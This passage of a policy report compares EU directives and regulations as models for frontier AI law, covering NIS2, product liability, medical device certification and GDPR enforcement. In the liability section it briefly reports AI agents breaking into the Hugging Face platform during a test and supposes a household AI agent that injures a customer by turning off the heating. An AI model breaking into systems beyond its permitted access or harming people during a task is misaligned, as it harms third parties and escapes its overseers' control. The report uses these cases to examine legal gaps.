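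The states still behind had different problems. Ireland did not publish its bill until 2026 (Irish Legal News, *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*). France folded the directive into a wider bill on critical infrastructure. *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France !* (Boero, 2026) attributed another postponement in October to a crowded parliamentary agenda and a dispute over encryption. The National Assembly has since adopted the bill (Dalloz Actualité, *L'Assemblée adopte enfin le projet de loi cybersécurité*).

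The possible fines are too small to change a government's priorities. *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (Irish Times, 2026) reports a lump sum that comes to roughly 50 cents per Irish resident, though daily payments would add to it. Industry groups also warn, according to Brussels Signal, that firms operating in several states cannot tell which obligations apply to them or from when. Because NIS2 sets a minimum, the finished national laws differ too. Hungary, for instance, requires covered companies to commission an independent cybersecurity audit every two years, which the directive does not.

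### The Product Liability Directive and AI

The EU replaced its 1985 product liability rules with Directive 2024/2853, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, list the main changes:

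- Victims can claim for psychological harm, for lost or corrupted data and for property damage of any amount.
- Manufacturers are liable for defects that arise while they still control the product, for instance if they fail to supply a security update.
- Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claim is likely to be right.

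States must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products placed on the market from that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed progress less than four months before the deadline.

| Progress in August 2026, according to Reed Smith | States |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
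| First steps but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria will almost certainly be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November and the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. If a defective app sold in Austria on 10 December destroys someone's data, that person will have to sue under an Austrian law of 1988. Lawyers have long disputed whether software is a product under the old rules.

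This is a maximum harmonisation directive, but the national laws still differ. The most important difference for frontier AI is the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive lets states exclude this defence. Freeman and colleagues list nine states, including Germany, that have chosen to keep it, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

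Suppose a household AI agent turns off the heating in January and injures an elderly customer, and no test had ever revealed such behaviour in any model. The developer could raise this as a defence in Germany but not in Finland. AI developers often cannot predict how a new model will behave, so they would probably rely on this defence more than kettle manufacturers do.

Other differences may be unlawful. Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for presuming a defect, and Reed Smith notes that the directive does not expressly permit this. Denmark wants to keep a rule that makes distributors liable unless they can show they were not at fault. Denmark would also let courts order a company to create new documents from existing information, whereas Finland would not let courts use fines to enforce disclosure. Judges could take years to decide which of these choices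 the directive allows.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for cases where national law requires victims to prove fault. Fault is hard to prove when the evidence lies in a company's logs and training records. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It would have let each state define fault.

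A 2024 study by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker for the European Parliament's research service recommended a regulation on software liability instead, to avoid fragmentation. The Commission adopted neither approach. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposal, and formally did so on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk et al., 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). It saw no prospect of agreement and was also trying to simplify EU law.

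The withdrawal left the question to 27 sets of national rules with no common minimum. The product liability directive fills only part of the gap, because it compensates only individuals and applies only to products on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the directive, even if every state had transposed it, both because it is a company and because the harm happened in testing.

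Jahangir (2026) observes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that such incidents have revived the debate. In October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president split over AI liability rules in the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialists called the withdrawal a big mistake, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act covering testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply is weak on compensation, because victims do not receive the fines the AI Act provides for.

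### What directives do well

The case for directives is strongest in liability. A claim for damages depends on many parts of a country's legal system, including its rules on evidence, its methods of calculating compensation and its views on pain and suffering. Finnish and Danish courts handle disclosure differently in all civil cases, and a single EU procedure for AI claims alone would fit badly with both. A directive can settle the point that matters most to victims, for example that software counts as a product, and let national courts apply it using their usual rules and methods.

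Letting states make some choices themselves also makes agreement possible. The 1985 directive took nine years to negotiate, and governments settled partly because each could decide whether to allow the development risk defence. Four decades later, Finland and Germany still have different rules on it.

The 2024 platform work directive, which covers people who find jobs through apps, has a similar history. The Commission's proposal contained EU-wide criteria for presuming that such a worker is an employee, and governments agreed only after negotiators had left the criteria to national law. No government voted against the final text. In his blog post *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of a European, 2026), Philipp Dunkel points out that two months before the deadline of 2 December 2026, the directive was not fully in force in any member state. He objects that this method lets any government "undo a shared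 decision by doing nothing". Leaving details to national law helps win governments' votes for a directive, but it doesn't secure a majority in national parliaments for the laws that implement it.

States can also use their freedom to protect people when the EU weakens its rules. The EU's directive on corporate due diligence requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains. A 2026 revision dropped the article requiring states to let victims sue. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that states should still let them sue, because private lawsuits help enforce the rules.

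Renewable energy is the best example of states experimenting usefully under a directive. A 2001 directive set each state an indicative target for renewable electricity, let it choose how to support producers, and required the Commission to compare the results. Germany guaranteed producers a fixed price per unit, known as a feed-in tariff, while Britain made electricity suppliers buy tradable certificates. In 2008 the Commission concluded that well-designed feed-in tariffs were generally the most efficient and effective kind of support. Other governments copied them. Ireland replaced its tender scheme with a feed-in tariff in 2006, and Britain added one for small installations in 2010. The tariffs' advantage lasted about a decade. They proved expensive as solar panels became cheaper, and from 2014 the Commission pushed states towards auctions.

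This experiment worked because each country's wind farms stayed in that country and officials could count them. Few provisions in a frontier AI law meet both conditions, but rules on whistleblower channels and court procedures do. If one state let staff report to an independent agency and another only to a prosecutor, officials could compare how many reports each received and how many led to action.

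### Signs that a directive is failing

The clearest early sign that a state may miss its deadline is that it has not published a bill. In August 2026, more than 20 months into the 24 allowed, twelve states had published no draft of the product liability law. Combining a directive with other measures in one bill is another warning sign, because a dispute over encryption or foreign investment can then delay unrelated duties, as happened with NIS2 in France.

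Diverging definitions are harder to spot than delays, since they can appear in laws passed on time. Finland's and Sweden's wording on "excessive difficulties" changes who wins a case, yet the Scoreboard's transposition figures would count both states as fully compliant until the Commission or a court objected. In a directive on frontier AI, the most important terms to check would be those that trigger a duty, especially "incident" and "loss of control". One state might require actual harm while another required only a clear risk of it. The EU and the three American states already differ in this way.

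The EU already has a way to catch such differences early in national technical rules. States must send the Commission their drafts before adopting them, and they sent 787 in the 2025 reporting period. A directive on frontier AI could extend that duty to the bills that transpose it, so that the Commission could object to a definition while a ministry could still change it. The Commission would need enough staff who understand frontier models to read 27 bills in the few months before they pass.

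## Writing one law for all states in EU product safety

The EU has replaced a series of product safety directives with regulations, for much the same reasons as in clinical trials. The AI Act comes from this field. Its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or keeps a robot away from workers, follow a method that EU legislators first used for pressure vessels and toys. Medical devices, which moved to a regulation in 2017, are the best test of how that method works when a single text applies in all member states.

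### Requirements in the law, details in standards

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community, the EU's forerunner, tried to write technical specifications for each product into its directives. Every government had to agree to every detail, and one directive could take ten years. In 1985 the Council adopted the New Approach, under which directives would contain only essential requirements, meaning the safety results that a product must achieve. The engineering detail would go into harmonised standards, technical documents that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Experts from industry write most of these standards.

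The machinery rules require a protective device to stand at an adequate distance from the danger zone. Many factory presses use a light curtain, a screen of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks one of them. The standard EN ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as S = K × T + C, where K is the speed of the approaching hand, T is the time the press needs to stop, and C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach through the beams before they detect it. If the beams are close enough together to detect a fingertip, C is zero. With a hand speed of 2,000 millimetres per second and a stopping time of 0.1 seconds, the curtain must then stand at least 200 millimetres from the danger zone.

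Manufacturers can choose whether to follow a harmonised standard. A product that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer that uses its own solution must prove that the solution is safe enough.

For riskier products, the manufacturer also needs a certificate from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has approved and notified to the Commission. Notified bodies are usually private companies. They examine the product's design, the factory's quality system or both. Manufacturers choose and pay their own certifier, and a certificate from one state is valid in all of them. Manufacturers assess less risky products themselves. National authorities then police the market and can test products and order their withdrawal.

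In 2008 the EU revised the method and renamed it the New Legislative Framework. A regulation tightened the rules for accrediting certifiers and checking products on sale, and a decision supplied model clauses for future product laws. The AI Act is built on this framework. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, trace the choice to a 2020 white paper in which the Commission suggested assessing high-risk AI before sale, much as toys, radio equipment and medical devices are assessed. They object that AI systems, unlike stand-alone products, are often part of complex social institutions, and that the Act leaves critical tasks to companies without adequate oversight.

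The objection has some force. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity, and it relies on standards for the detail. Most developers of systems on its list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, will assess their own compliance. Only biometric systems on that list may need assessment by a notified body.

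### Why regulations replaced directives

| Products | Old directive | Regulation | Applies from | Other changes the Commission wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1990 and 1993 | 2017/745 | 26 May 2021 | Stricter control of certifiers, better clinical evidence |
| Consumer products without rules of their own | 2001 | 2023/988 | 13 December 2024 | Duties for online marketplaces, cover for new technologies |
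| Machinery | 2006 | 2023/1230 | 20 January 2027 | Cover for software and self-learning safety components |
| Toys | 2009 | 2025/2509 | 1 August 2030 | Tighter limits on harmful chemicals, a digital product passport |

In all four cases, the Commission justified using a regulation by saying it spares manufacturers the differences and delays that come with transposition. Its 2021 machinery proposal listed differing interpretations caused by transposition among the old directive's main problems. For toys, the old directive also slowed updates, because every member state had to change its own law whenever the EU tightened the limit for a single chemical.

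Switching from directives to regulations made little difference to states that wanted stricter rules, because the old directives already left them almost no room to set their own. When the 2009 toy directive set new chemical limits, Germany asked to keep its own limits for arsenic, antimony and mercury. The Commission refused, and in 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the refusal.

A scandal added pressure to change the rules on medical devices. For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and surgeons gave them to several hundred thousand women around the world. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, but never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. French officials uncovered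 the fraud in 2010.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the directive imposed no general duty on certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court left their liability to patients to national law. German judges rejected the patient's claim, and in 2021 a French appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to other patients.

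A regulation with the same wording would not have stopped PIP, because the weaknesses were in the duties the directive placed on certifiers and in how states supervised them. The Commission had already begun to revise the device rules in 2008, before the scandal, and PIP influenced the content of the new law more than its legal form. Regulation 2017/745 requires certifiers to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years. It also brings in experts from the Commission and other states when a national authority assesses a company that wants to become a certifier.

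### Too few certifiers for medical devices

Stricter approval reduced the number of certifiers. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices at the time of the PIP scandal, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers also needed new certificates for devices already on sale, and the old ones were to expire by May 2024 at the latest.

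According to figures the Commission published in January 2023, 4,311 certificates issued under the old directives were due to expire in 2023 and another 17,095 in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024. Thousands of legal devices, including some that hospitals could not easily replace, would have had to leave the market because they had not been recertified in time.

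The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets out how legislators postponed the deadlines. The EU first moved the start of the medical devices regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2023 it extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. Laboratory and home tests have their own regulation, and the EU extended their transition in 2022 and again in 2024, with the last deadline now at the end of 2029. Some tests will therefore come fully under a 2017 law more than twelve years after its adoption, a longer wait than under NIS2, even with that directive's delays.

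By the end of 2025, 51 notified bodies had qualified for medical devices and 19 for tests. The Commission concedes that the extensions were a short-term solution that did not fix the structural problems. *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification* (Gemmell, 2026) still describes inconsistent interpretation across EU countries and backlogs caused by a shortage of notified bodies.

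The regulation's stricter requirements caused most of the shortage of certifiers, and a directive with the same requirements would also have overloaded them. But the uniform text made the shortage harder to escape. All manufacturers needed certificates under the same rules by the same date, so companies in well-prepared states competed for the same few certifiers as everyone else.

### What a single text left uneven

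The regulation did remove differences between national laws, so manufacturers in all states now use the same risk classes and rules on clinical evidence. The Commission's evaluation, finished at the end of 2025, found that the new rules had made devices safer and the market more transparent, but often at disproportionate cost. *Medical devices*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), also mentions delays in patients' access to devices.

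According to the European Commission, national authorities and notified bodies, which certify products, still do not apply the requirements consistently enough. Each state runs its own process for approving certifiers, with outside experts involved. These slow, separate processes limit capacity and lead to uneven supervision, which in turn leads certifiers to assess similar products differently. A manufacturer cannot predict how long certification will take or how much clinical evidence its certifier will want.

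National authorities even disagree about which products the law covers. They may differ over whether an app is a medical device, or over its risk class. They have a procedure for settling such questions among themselves, and the Commission now wants to write it into the regulation. A similar dispute over a frontier model would matter more, because a single classification would decide whether the developer had any serious duties.

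The latest reform, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, is again a regulation. It keeps national authorities in charge, although many of those consulted had asked for more central control. Its main changes are:

- Joint teams of national, Commission and foreign experts would inspect notified bodies at least every two years, where they now take part mainly in approving them.
- The European Medicines Agency would help national authorities coordinate, for instance on borderline products and market surveillance.
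- Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Certifiers would review devices periodically instead, depending on their risk.
- Notified bodies would examine fewer files for low- and medium-risk devices and could replace some site visits with remote audits.
- They would make unannounced audits only when they had a reason to.

The Commission estimates that the measures would save more than €3 billion a year. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) describes a separate draft from the same month that would set common procedures for notified bodies' assessments. Drafters can therefore make certifiers more consistent by regulating how they work as well as what they check, without moving their work to Brussels.

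The limit on unannounced audits would undo part of the response to PIP. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* called the change a danger to patients. TÜV-Verband is the trade body for Germany's technical inspection companies, including TÜV Rheinland, and it has a commercial interest because its members sell audits. Its concern is still reasonable, because a manufacturer that swaps materials can easily hide the swap before an announced visit, and a certifier may have no other reason to suspect it.

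The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text.

### A method built around a fixed purpose

Product safety law starts from what a product is for. The manufacturer of a press, for example, declares its purpose, and engineers then list the ways it could injure someone during that use or foreseeable misuse. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems work the same way. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, an AI component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component also counts as a safety component if its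 failure would endanger people or property.

A frontier model lacks this starting point, because its developer sells it for writing, programming, research and uses that customers have yet to invent. Legislators added general-purpose models to the AI Act only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act sorts these models into two groups, with and without systemic risk, whereas it grades other AI by use. Carey argues that the systemic-risk category leaves companies to decide much of what the risk consists of. Carey concludes that "systemic risk" is too vague a basis for deciding what the law requires of the models, not that they should go unregulated.

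Standards are also harder to write for frontier models. The light-curtain formula works because engineers have measured how fast hands move and can time how long a press takes to stop. Nobody has a comparable formula linking a model's score on a biology test to the chance that someone uses it to make a weapon. A committee could still write a useful standard for running the tests, documenting them and securing the results, but it could not yet set a generally accepted safety figure like the 200 millimetres.

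Even the standards for ordinary high-risk AI were late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. States were also slow to set up their authorities, even though the AI Act is a regulation. The amending regulation gives both delays as the reason for postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Defenders of the method can reply that legislators designed essential requirements to outlast technical change. A rule that a guard must be an adequate distance from the hazard applies to a steel barrier, a light curtain and a camera that recognises people. The 1993 medical devices directive remained in force long enough to cover phone apps, which legislators did not have in mind when they passed it. A duty to assess and reduce a model's most serious risks could likewise still apply in ten years, whatever models can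 do by then.

The reply is right about the wording of the law, but the method also needs someone outside the company to judge whether a product achieves the required result. An experienced inspector can judge the guard on a press without a standard, but the developer of a frontier model usually knows far more about it than any authority does. Without agreed tests, a broad requirement comes close to letting the developer decide whether its own model complies. The EU's legislators were unwilling to let the requirements for high-risk AI systems apply before the standards were ready.

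Frontier developers are better placed than most companies affected by that postponement. Many of the others are small firms for which standards are the cheapest way to learn what the law requires, while a frontier developer can afford its own safety researchers. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did start on time in August 2025, about three weeks after independent experts finished a code of practice. Broad legal requirements can therefore work without harmonised standards, as long as somebody produces usable guidance quickly.

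### Certifying models that change within months

Notified bodies would receive far fewer applications for frontier AI than they did for medical devices. They had to replace more than 20,000 medical device certificates, while only a small number of companies train models above the EU's compute threshold.

Speed would be the greater difficulty, because certifying a medical device often takes more than a year and a developer may replace a model sooner than that. One idea worth copying from the device reform would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree in advance on a list of changes the manufacturer could make without further approval. A similar plan for a frontier model might let a developer fix errors and update safety filters freely, but require a new assessment before the developer gave the model access to new tools or trained it much further.

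A certifier's independence would also be harder to protect. PIP chose and paid its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, but a certifier of medical devices has many other customers. A firm that certified only frontier models would have perhaps a dozen possible clients, so it could not easily afford to lose one. Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's findings, but a developer there can still hire a different auditor the next year. Drafters could have the authority assign the certifier, or pay it from a levy on developers.

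The amending regulation should help avoid another shortage of certifiers. Certifiers that already work under other product laws can apply once, through a joint procedure, for approval under the AI Act. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, they may also, under certain conditions, assess AI in the products they know. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so it will help only manufacturers that apply early.

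### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct requirements

Until July 2026, a warehouse robot that used AI to avoid people fell under the Machinery Regulation, and its AI was due to fall under the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well. The AI Act divides the product laws it overlaps with into two groups. For products in Section A, its requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a handful of its articles apply, and the EU must write the AI requirements into the product's own rules.

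The amending regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Its preamble says that applying both laws might lead to overlaps and that machinery is a specific sector that needs simpler rules. KAN, a German occupational safety body, recalls in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation for preventing accidents at work, the change in practice frees machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations.

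The EU still intends machines to meet requirements equivalent to the AI Act's. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself and which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months. The new rules must match the AI Act's on matters such as risk management, human oversight, logs and incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation already requires a notified body to check safety components that use self-learning AI.

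Manufacturers gain a single set of documents and certifiers who know their machines, but the two versions of the AI requirements could diverge, particularly if legislators later change one and forget the other. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the EU diplomatic service's copy of the Council's announcement, promises "a more harmonised implementation" of AI rules across the EU. That may well be true for robot makers in different countries, but a robot and a recruitment system will now follow separate texts.

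The reform proposed in December 2025 would also move medical devices to Section B, and the Commission told the Council in June 2026 that the change for machinery did not affect this plan. In the same statement, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about a deadline for products that stay in Section A. It has until August 2027 to decide where an existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and can remove the duplicate duties there. The Commission fears that a fixed date will make this a one-time exercise, although new overlaps will appear whenever the EU revises a product law.

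None of this changes the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. If a robot maker builds a frontier model into its machine, the model's developer answers to the Commission for the model, while the robot maker deals with its national machinery authority. Legislators could hand robots to machinery specialists because a robot has a known job in a known kind of workplace. A frontier model belongs to no single sector, so its supervisor has to consider factories, hospitals and weapons laboratories together.

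## Enforcing one law through many authorities under the GDPR

Many certifiers and national authorities apply the single text of the medical device rules. The GDPR also relies on many authorities to enforce one law, in its case on personal data. Its largest cases concern companies much like the frontier developers, most of which run their European business from Dublin.

### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

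Under the Data Protection Directive of 1995, each member state wrote its own data protection law and chose its own penalties. A company with branches in several states could be subject to several laws and authorities for the same database. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) describes ending this fragmentation as a central objective of the GDPR. For the most serious violations, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

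The regulation still leaves many choices to the states through what lawyers call open clauses. Commentators usually count more than 50, but totals vary because some clauses require states to legislate and others only allow it. One such choice is the age at which children can consent alone to online services. Belgium chose 13, Austria 14 and France 15, while Germany kept the default of 16. A games app that signs up a 14-year-old therefore needs a parent's consent in Germany and France but not in Austria or Belgium.

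Some national differences affect enforcement. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023), on which the national authorities sit, notes that Denmark's legal system leaves fines to the courts. Slovenia's authority could not issue fines under the GDPR until Slovenia passed its implementing law in 2023, five years after the regulation took effect. States can be as late in passing the national law that supports a regulation as in transposing a directive.

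Many of the businesses and other groups the Commission consulted said that authorities' differing interpretations of the same words cause more trouble than open clauses do. Authorities in three states take three different views of the legal ground for using patients' data in a clinical trial. Some authorities publish national guidelines that conflict with the Board's. Where one country has several authorities, as Germany does, they sometimes contradict one another. A company may therefore need different documents for different states, as it did under the directive.

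### How the one-stop-shop works

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, one authority takes charge of a company active in several member states. For example, if a woman in Vienna complains about a messaging app whose main EU office is in Dublin, the Irish authority would normally lead the case.

1. The Austrian authority receives the complaint and passes it to the Irish authority, which becomes the lead authority because the company's main EU establishment is in Ireland. Authorities in other states where the app substantially affects people also have a say.
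2. The Irish authority investigates, largely under Irish procedural law, and hears the company.
3. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection".
4. If it accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others have two weeks to respond. If it does not, it refers the dispute to the Board.
5. The Board decides the disputed points by a two-thirds majority, normally within one month, or two in complex cases. If it cannot reach that majority, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks.
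6. The Irish authority adopts the final decision within a month and must follow the Board. If the outcome is to reject the complaint, the Austrian authority issues the decision, so that the woman can challenge it in an Austrian court.

Between May 2018 and early November 2023, lead authorities issued 1,436 draft decisions and finalized 990 of them. The Board settled nine disputes in that period, and in all nine it told the lead authority to change its draft. Eight of those drafts came from the Irish authority and one from the French.

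The lead authority does not control every case. If a case affects people in only one state, the authority there can handle it, and authorities used this procedure 107 times. In an emergency, any authority can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can pursue it separately.

### WhatsApp's fine

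In December 2018, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating whether WhatsApp had told people clearly what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. It sent its draft decision to the other authorities in December 2020, and eight of them objected. The Data Protection Commission (2022) reports that it could not reach agreement with them and triggered the dispute procedure on 3 June 2021. The Board decided on 28 July, and Ireland announced the fine on 2 September.

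Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The Board required Ireland to reassess and increase the fine, taking into account the turnover of Facebook, WhatsApp's parent company. The final fine was €225 million. According to GRC World Forums, Ireland also had to find a further breach because WhatsApp had not properly described the "legitimate interests" it relied on to use people's data.

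Even the higher fine was small relative to the company's size. Facebook's revenue in 2020 was about $86 billion, so the 4% limit was roughly $3.4 billion. The fine was equivalent to $266 million, or 0.3% of that revenue (Humphries, 2021, *WhatsApp fined a record 225 mln euro by Ireland over privacy*). The top of Ireland's proposed range would have been about 0.07%. WhatsApp called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court.

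The case took about 33 months. The Irish authority worked on it for the first 24 before sharing a draft that the other authorities could object to. The objections and the dispute added about nine months, of which the Board needed less than two. Review by the other authorities raised the fine several times over but caused only a minor part of the delay.

### Fines, complaints and staff by country

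In autumn 2023 the Board collected self-reported figures from the national authorities, and the Commission used them in its 2024 report. Some authorities left gaps, and the 2023 figures covered only part of the year.

Data protection authorities had by then imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland accounted for €2.8 billion, or two-thirds. Luxembourg followed with €746 million, nearly all from one fine on Amazon, then Italy with €197 million and France with €131 million. Estonia's fines came to €201,000. These totals mostly reflect where large companies have their European headquarters. German authorities imposed the most fines (2,106), followed by Spain's (1,596), while Finland's imposed 20.

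Comparing complaints with corrective decisions, which include reprimands and orders as well as fines, gives a better indication of how readily an authority acts. The table covers the five countries with the most complaints in 2022.

| | Complaints | Corrective decisions | Decisions per 100 complaints | Staff | Complaints per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 32,300 | 3,261 | 10.1 | 1,046 | 31 |
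| Italy | 30,880 | 222 | 0.7 | 148 | 209 |
| Spain | 15,128 | 774 | 5.1 | 218 | 69 |
| Netherlands | 13,133 | 17 | 0.1 | 174 | 76 |
| France | 12,193 | 178 | 1.5 | 270 | 45 |

Staffing probably explains part of the difference, since Germany had far more staff per complaint than Italy. But Spanish and Dutch staff had similar workloads, and Spain made about forty times as many corrective decisions per complaint as the Netherlands. These ratios are rough because authorities may count complaints differently, one decision can cover many complaints, and some decisions come from investigations that began without a complaint. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

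The privacy advocacy group noyb, which files many complaints itself, calculated in 2025 that 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine. This low share does not prove lax enforcement, because authorities consider many complaints trivial and have settled more than 20,000 amicably. But a settlement can give one person what they asked for without changing how the company treats everyone else.

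Authorities have grown, but most still consider themselves too small. Between 2020 and 2024, staff increased by more than a quarter in 14 states and budgets by more than half in 13, while Greece's budget fell by 15%. In the Board's survey, 57% of authorities said they were not properly equipped for cross-border cooperation, and only five thought they had enough staff. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) conducted 70 interviews with authorities in all 27 states (Riehle 2024, *GDPR in Practice*). Most authorities struggle with large numbers of complaints, too little money and staff, and a growing workload, according to FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*. They also find it hard to compete with private companies for technical specialists, according to the Commission.

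The average time to close a complaint ranged from two months in Spain to 18 in Romania. Ireland's median was three months, among the shortest in Europe. These figures mostly reflect routine complaints, and the largest investigations take far longer. Ireland opened an inquiry in September 2021 into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China and did not decide it until spring 2025.

### Is Ireland lenient or overloaded?

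Critics suspect the Irish authority of being lenient with companies that bring the country jobs and tax revenue. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved.

The authority's defence is its output since then. It issued the largest GDPR fine on record, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, and TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* reports that its €530 million fine on TikTok was the largest of 2025. By November 2023 it had issued 382 draft decisions, more than twice as many as all the German authorities together. Its staff grew from 145 in 2020 to 260 in 2024. It told the Board that 200 people worked on cross-border cooperation. The German authorities reported 24 in total, though three gave no figure.

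Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A draft decision can merely record that a company and a complainant have settled, and Ireland is among the countries that settle most. In the Meta case, Ireland proposed no fine, but other authorities objected and the Board instructed it to impose one. That fine and the Board's increase to WhatsApp's fine added at least €1.37 billion, about half of Ireland's €2.8 billion total.

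More recent cases support Ireland. The other authorities raised no objection to its draft on TikTok in 2025. That year authorities started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, up from 982 in 2024, and the Board adopted no binding decisions for the second year running. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that the Board sees this as a sign of growing consensus. Lead authorities may also have learned which drafts the others will reject, and objectors may have become more selective. Under any of these explanations, the threat of being overruled could still be useful.

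The authority and its defenders also attribute delay to complexity. Large companies have capable lawyers, the legal questions are often new, and courts overturn decisions mainly over procedure or the amount of a fine. In Belgium, 39% of court challenges succeeded. An authority that hurries a hearing can lose the whole case, so it works carefully partly to protect its decisions in court. This is a plausible explanation for the two years before the WhatsApp draft. It is less convincing for the proposed fine, because the Board concluded within weeks that the same conduct warranted a much higher one.

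It is impossible to tell from any of these figures whether authorities were lenient or cautious. FRA found in its interviews that most authorities operate independently of their governments, and an authority that expects years of litigation may propose a low fine without wanting to please the company.

### The procedural regulation of 2025

In October 2022, the Board sent the Commission a list of national procedural rules it wanted the EU to harmonise, and the Commission proposed a regulation the following July. The EU published the final version as Regulation 2025/2518 on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*. eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* gives 2 April 2027 as the date the regulation starts to apply, nearly nine years after the GDPR did.

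The European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) bring the other authorities in much earlier. Within three months of confirming that it is in charge, the lead authority must send them a summary of the main facts, the legal issues and the planned scope of the investigation, and they have four weeks to comment. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent decision. In simple cases, the lead authority can skip the summary but must send a draft decision within 12 months. A complaint can also end early if the company has stopped the breach and the complainant does not object within four weeks.

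For a disputed and complex case, the time limits add up as follows.

| Step | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| Lead authority confirms that it is in charge | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends a draft decision | 15 months, plus 12 in exceptional cases |
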